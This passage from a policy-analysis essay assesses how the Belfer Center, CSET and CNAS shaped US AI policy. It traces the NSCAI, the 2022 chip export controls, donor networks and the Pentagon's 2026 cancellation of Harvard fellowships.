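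The parts of the essay that sound most like Allison had less influence on the commission's report. The essay asks whether the United States and China should explore developing military AI jointly, as Secretary of War Henry Stimson considered doing with the Soviet Union and the atomic bomb in 1945, and which lessons of Cold War arms control might apply. Schmidt and Work's letter raises neither question, though the full report did propose asking Russia and China to commit to human control over nuclear weapons, a limit that Allen and Chan had also raised.

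The letter also covers chips, which the Belfer essay mostly passes over. Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power". The commission, which had 13 other members and a full-time staff, gave chips their own section and warned that a single plant close to China made most of the world's most advanced ones. Chips became central to US policy on AI.

### *The Great Tech Rivalry*

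Allison returned to the subject in December 2021, two months after the commission closed. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) compared US and Chinese progress over 20 years in AI, 5G, quantum information science, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. Schmidt was one of six outside reviewers, along with a former secretary of the Navy and an executive from the chipmaker Qualcomm.

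The chapter on AI relies heavily on Schmidt and his commission. Its list of key sources begins with Schmidt, Matheny (by then at the National Security Council), the NSCAI and CSET. Its main finding is that China is now a "full-spectrum peer competitor", a judgment that Allison and colleagues present as "the words of Eric Schmidt". The footnote cites the essay by Allison and Schmidt, and the phrase had first appeared in print under Allison's name alone. A reader could easily count three sources for this judgment (Allison, Schmidt and the Belfer report) when there is only one.

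Some of the evidence also changed between the essay and the report. In the essay, five of the world's top ten AI startups and nine of the 20 most valuable internet companies were Chinese. In the report, the numbers were three and seven. The report doesn't mention the change, and its verdict on China is the same. Allison and colleagues also wrote that Chinese startups had received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, but the article they cite came out in February 2018 and covered 2017.

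The report is still more useful than the essay. It covers more technologies, names its sources, and finds that America retained its dominance in semiconductors. But it is weak evidence of influence on government, because so much of its content on AI came from a government commission.

### The race argument since then

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models still come from American companies, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China is therefore a serious competitor, as Allison and Schmidt insisted when many Americans doubted it, but it has not quickly passed the United States. The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, which the Belfer Center's defense program published in 2025, ranked the United States ahead of China in all five technologies it covered, including AI.

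Defenders of the essay can reply that its forecast assumed no change in US policy. That policy did change, most obviously when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022. If those controls slowed China, the warning may have been right when Schmidt and Allison gave it. But they did not propose such controls in the essay, so it deserves little credit for them.

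Other critics object to the idea of a race, regardless of who is ahead. The Batch summarized the worry that promoting military AI could start an arms race like the nuclear one, and that closer ties between the military and private companies could encourage conflict. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology and war, wrote about six premises that the commission had left unexamined and discussed them with Hendrix (2021) in *AI and National Security*.

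Allison and Schmidt partly anticipated the first worry. They noted that both sides in the nuclear race eventually reached a point where neither could attack without being destroyed, which made them cautious, but they had "not been able to identify" anything similar for AI. This is a serious problem for their argument, because in a race with no stable end, each side has a reason to keep going and neither reaches a point at which it has won.

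### Schmidt's interests

Critics also asked what Schmidt and his fellow commissioners stood to gain. The Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) pointed out that several came from companies competing for Pentagon contracts, including a $10 billion cloud computing project. Schmidt had been on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2019 and had since invested in Rebellion Defense, a military contractor. Some of the commission's recommendations would have the Pentagon work more closely with the technology industry.

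The commission's defense was its openness. NSCAI's *Preface* lists five public meetings and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. Some of this openness was compulsory, because a federal judge had ruled, in a case brought by the privacy group EPIC, that the commission was subject to public-records and open-meetings laws. Expertise is a better defense, because few people outside these companies had run large AI projects, and a commission without company members would have known less.

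The same concern applies to the Belfer essay. Allison and Schmidt's list of "headwinds" facing American AI included further regulation, laws that make it hard to compile large data sets, and antitrust action against "America's national champions". These may be real obstacles, but Google had a great deal to lose from all three. Readers of the 2019 version could not take Google's interest into account, because they did not know that a former head of the company had probably helped to write it.

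Schmidt's philanthropy drew criticism too. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House science office. Eric Lander, who had served with Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board, led the office until that February. The office's general counsel at the time had raised ethical concerns about the ties to Schmidt. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of several organizations helping an office that had long been short of money.

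## Belfer people in office, compared with CSET and CNAS

In fall 2021, the Belfer Center's newsletter listed 14 members of its community who were working in the Biden administration, from the national security adviser to a recent graduate on a one-year Pentagon fellowship (*Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation*, 2021).

Careers might show influence that doesn't appear in footnotes, but a career is evidence of the center's influence on AI policy only if the job involved AI or technology and the person brought something from the center to it.

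### The 2021 list

Most of the 14 had jobs with little connection to AI. Bonnie Jenkins ran arms control at the State Department, for example, and Meredith Berger looked after the Navy's energy and installations. Six people worked more directly on technology policy:

| Person | Role at the center, as listed | Job in fall 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan | None given | National security adviser |
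| Eric Lander | None given | Head of the White House science office |
| Aditi Kumar | Executive director | Adviser on industrial policy at the Pentagon |
| Marcus Comiter | Nonresident fellow | Head of an AI engineering division at the JAIC |
| Raina Davis | Student fellow | Director of research and analysis at the NSCAI |
| Aoibheann Thinnes | Student liaison for two projects | One-year fellow on industrial policy at the Pentagon |

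The two most powerful people in the table have the least clear connections to the center. Davis worked for a commission that Congress had created, so she wasn't in the administration. Only Kumar had helped run the center.

Some of the other ties came through Ash Carter. Sasha Baker, whom Biden had nominated to a senior Pentagon policy job, was a former Belfer senior fellow, but she had also been Carter's deputy chief of staff when he was secretary of defense. Her Pentagon experience probably qualified her more than the fellowship did.

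### Sullivan, Kumar and Comiter

Sullivan had advised Hillary Clinton at the State Department and Biden when he was vice president, long before 2021, so he would almost certainly have been a candidate for national security adviser without any link to Harvard. His decisions on technology mattered a great deal, but the newsletter is not evidence that the center influenced them.

Kumar is a stronger case. She was the center's executive director, sat on its board and led its work on economic diplomacy. After her first Pentagon job she became principal deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology quickly. Carter had created the unit as secretary in 2015, and Kumar later worked under him at Harvard. She may well have absorbed his views on how the Pentagon should deal with technology companies. If so, the center helped keep a network of like-minded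 people together between administrations. But the unit was Carter's idea, and he set it up before he returned to Harvard. Kumar had also been a management consultant and a project manager at the World Economic Forum, and either job would have been useful preparation.

Comiter's case is the easiest to test because he published specific advice. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Belfer report, he explained how small changes to an input, such as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, can fool an AI system. These weaknesses come from the way the systems learn, so engineers can't patch them as they would a software bug. Comiter proposed "AI security compliance" programs, similar to the rules that protect payment card data. Organizations would have to assess how vulnerable a system was before using it, and the government would make compliance mandatory for some uses.

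In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles for AI that included testing the safety and security of its systems. This matches Comiter's advice only loosely, because the principles contained no compliance program like the one he proposed. They also came from the Defense Innovation Board, which had started work on them in 2018, before his report appeared. Allen and Chan had already recommended work on attacks against AI in 2017. Comiter's job at the JAIC gave him a chance to make its systems more secure, but his work there as an engineer would not show that his report changed policy.

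### The return to Harvard

Several senior officials moved to the center after Biden left office. According to the Belfer Center, Sullivan became the Kissinger Professor of the Practice of Statecraft and World Order in 2025, and Nicholas Burns returned to the faculty after serving as ambassador to China. Kumar and Kathleen Hicks, who as deputy secretary of defense had ordered the JAIC's merger into a larger office, became senior fellows in the defense and technology program. They were among more than 50 new fellows and visiting scholars announced that fall (Belfer Center, 2025).

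The officials took these appointments after leaving government, so the appointments can't explain anything they did there. Sullivan, for example, worked on China policy before he joined the center. The appointments could influence policy later if students or a future administration take up what these people teach and write. For now, they are better evidence that the center attracts former officials than that it influences what officials do in office.

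### Buchanan, Matheny and shared credit

Ben Buchanan is missing from the 2021 list, although he did more on AI policy than most of the people on it. He was at the Belfer Center in about 2016, while working on *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, an introduction to the technology. He then taught at Georgetown University and did research at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the Biden administration he was director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and later the White House special adviser for AI.

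Greg Allen interviewed Buchanan for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) and recalled that they had met at Belfer. They discussed Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which Buchanan said explicitly put AI on a par with earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. He also said that AI was the first of these revolutionary technologies that the Pentagon had not funded.

Both points resemble ones in the Allen–Chan report. This is probably the best evidence that the report's thinking reached the White House, because Buchanan, a senior adviser on AI, had known one of its authors while both were writing at Belfer. But the resemblance doesn't prove influence. The comparison with nuclear weapons predated the report and was widespread by 2024. Buchanan had also studied AI for years at Georgetown and could have reached the same view on his own.

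Jason Matheny's career makes it even harder to divide the credit. After commissioning the Allen–Chan report, he became CSET's founding director in 2019, served on the NSCAI, and worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), government records show that he hired Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Allen was already an adjunct fellow at CNAS when Belfer published the report.

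It makes more sense to credit the institution where someone did the work that a particular decision drew on than to credit every institution they passed through. The latter would count Buchanan three times, for Belfer, CSET and Georgetown, and Allen twice, for Belfer and CNAS. Buchanan's early interest in machine learning may be credited to Belfer, but he did his work on chips at CSET.

### Three different organizations

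| | Belfer Center | CSET | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1973, now part of the Harvard Kennedy School | 2019, part of Georgetown University | 2007, independent |
| Main funders | The Belfer family and other donors | Open Philanthropy, with $97 million in grants from 2019 to 2021 | A mix of foundations, companies and governments |
| Size | More than 150 resident scholars, on many subjects | Dozens of staff, on technology and security | Dozens of staff, on defense and foreign policy |
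| Usual output | Teaching, fellowships, scholarship and reports | Detailed research on AI, chips and skilled workers | Policy reports, war games and commentary |
| Officials under Biden | Kumar, Comiter | Matheny, Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan | Kurt Campbell, Ely Ratner |

The funding figures are for multi-year grants, not annual budgets. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $55 million before its launch and another $42 million in 2021.

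CSET has the largest share of officials working on AI and technology. CNAS had more senior people in the administration than the table shows, but many of them worked on Asia or on defense in general. Campbell, who co-founded CNAS, coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the National Security Council, and Ratner, a former executive vice president, did similar work at the Pentagon. Belfer is the largest of the three, but much of its work covers other subjects, such as nuclear weapons, the Middle East and the Arctic. It also educates students, who may not reach senior jobs for 20 years.

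The University of Pennsylvania's think tank index doesn't show whether Belfer, CSET or CNAS had the most effect on AI policy. James McGann, who ran it, asked think tanks, academics, journalists and donors to nominate and rank organizations. Their answers can show which organizations people in the field know and respect, which matters because officials are more likely to read work from a place they have heard of. But respondents could not have known most of the organizations well, and an older center at a famous university has an advantage over CSET, which was founded in 2019. Belfer also ranked first among university-affiliated think tanks, a category that excludes CNAS. McGann published the last edition in January 2021, before the Biden administration had made its main decisions on AI.

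### The controls on chip exports

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains that the rules kept American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The rules also applied to some goods that foreign companies made with American technology. This was one of the most important US decisions on AI, and there is unusually good evidence of how officials reached it.

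Much of that evidence comes from The Wire China (2025), which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. The first Trump administration had already used export controls against the Chinese technology company Huawei. The 2019 controls did little damage because companies said that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration extended them to foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, then leading research at the NSCAI, recalled that this showed the government could exploit a chokepoint in the supply chain.

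The NSCAI recommended export controls in its 2021 report. At CSET, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports that urged the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three, and Matheny and McGuire, had joined the administration. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra played a key role in designing the policy and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to support it. Sullivan backed the plan, and Biden approved it by early 2022.

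The administration's controls closely, but not exactly, matched CSET's work. In 2020 Khan and Carrick Flynn, another CSET researcher, had argued for denying China chipmaking equipment so that it would have to keep buying chips from democracies. The administration also started with controls on the equipment, but then went further than Khan and Flynn had proposed by adding controls on the AI chips themselves.

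Allen called CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on the policy. His opinion carries some weight because he had connections to both Belfer and CNAS and named neither. But he also knew Buchanan, and many of the officials who described the decision had helped to make it, so they had reason to emphasize the role of experts like themselves. Buchanan has since argued that technical understanding influences chip policy more than passion or lobbying does, according to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. This argument also reflects well on Buchanan, who has a good deal of technical understanding.

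The administration would probably have introduced some new controls without CSET. The Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines, both parties in Congress supported a tough policy, and by the presidential transition officials already had instructions to work on equipment controls. Events also affected the timing. Nvidia was about to start full production of a more powerful chip, the H100, and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added to officials' sense of urgency. But the people from CSET knew the supply chain in detail and had thought about which parts of it to control. Without them, the administration would probably have acted later or more narrowly.

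CNAS and Belfer have much weaker claims. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), a commentary that CNAS also published, concluded that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right. It came out two months after the decision, so it could help defend the policy but not create it. Campbell and other CNAS alumni were in government at the time, but others have the leading roles in the accounts of the decision. Belfer's *The Great Tech Rivalry* covered semiconductors in December 2021, when Chhabra and his colleagues were already well into their work. The center's main connections to the policy are Buchanan, who had left years earlier, and Sullivan, who joined the faculty afterwards.

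A policy that depends on a few experts is also easier to undo once they leave. By August 2025 the second Trump administration had made deep cuts to the National Security Council. That month it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell China some AI chips it had banned, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. One former official compared the situation to running a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists".

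### Donors and staff networks

CSET has drawn more criticism than Belfer for its success in placing people in government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from 2023, described how Open Philanthropy funded think tanks and paid the salaries of staff in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. CNAS had also received several grants from Open Philanthropy, including one for Paul Scharre's work.

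Researchers such as Deborah Raji objected that the network would draw attention to speculative dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument in 2024 about the law Matheny had used to hire Buchanan, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government.

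The organizations replied that donors did not control their work. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that its fellowships did not serve particular policy goals and that the government needed them because it had too few technical staff. However, Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity".

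The charge that a donor was paying a White House official is weak in Buchanan's case. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The chip controls are not good evidence that Anthropic's interests drove policy either, because CSET researchers were arguing for controls in 2020, before the company existed. Anthropic later supported the controls, and Chhabra went on to lead its national security policy (ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). The more serious concern is selection: a donor can fund more of the people who already agree with it, without telling them what to think, and officials then hear that view more often.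 The same could be true of any large donor, including the Belfer family, but Belfer's AI researchers depend less on a single funder with a well-known position on AI.

### The Pentagon's break with Harvard

Belfer also had a much older way of reaching officials, its National Security Fellowship. Graham Allison and the historian Ernest May founded it in 1984, and more than 800 people have since taken part, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard leaders salute National Security Fellows* (2026). The fellows are mostly colonels and officers of similar rank, who spend a year taking classes, leading seminars and joining working groups. Many go on to more senior jobs, so the program has regularly exposed future military leaders to the center's ideas.

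On February 6, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth discontinued graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard for active-duty personnel, starting in the 2026–27 school year. He did so in *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth, who has a master's degree from the Kennedy School, accused Harvard's faculty of bias against the military and Harvard's administration of "troubling partnerships with foreign adversaries". Officers already at Harvard, including 12 in the Belfer program, could finish their studies.

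Hegseth also complained that officers came back from Harvard with "heads full of globalist and radical ideologies", as quoted in Duke Law's *Defense Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University* (2026). His complaint implies that Harvard has a great deal of influence, but he gave no evidence that any officers had changed their minds, so it is no better evidence than a think tank's praise for itself.

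Three weeks later Hegseth extended the policy. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) canceled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions. Harvard lost the most, 21, followed by Johns Hopkins with 11, Saint Louis University with eight and MIT with seven. Georgetown lost six, and CNAS, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations lost two each. CSET was not named, and Georgetown's six places were not necessarily connected to it. CSET and CNAS both relied less on visiting officers than Belfer did.

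The Pentagon said it had considered intellectual freedom, ties to adversaries and public opposition to the department but did not publish its analysis, according to ACE's *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026), a brief from an association of American universities. The decision may also hurt the military. Carnegie Mellon, which lost five fellowships, is home to the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (Ma, *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*, 2026). Carrie Lee, who used to teach at one of the military's own colleges, told NOTUS that the department was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was turning to AI.

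Harvard has tried to preserve its ties to the military. WBUR's *Harvard Kennedy School offers contingency plans to military students* (2026) reports that the Kennedy School let active-duty students defer for up to four years and arranged for other public policy schools to consider them quickly. At a reception for the last group of National Security Fellows that spring, speakers called the break a hiatus. A separate, privately funded Kennedy School scholarship has brought in several veterans. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs* (2026) reports that one of them, Gannon Hendrick, said he had retired from the Army Reserve before enrolling because he couldn't tell whether the order applied to him. Veterans like Hendrick may still go into policy work, but they will not take what they learn back to a military command.

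By August the Pentagon had chosen other partners, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Virginia Tech, to host senior officers, according to The College Fix's *Department of War taps Virginia Tech, UNC Chapel Hill* (2026). In November Hegseth issued 33 directives to overhaul the military's own colleges, Fletcher (2026) reported in *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on ‘victory’*.
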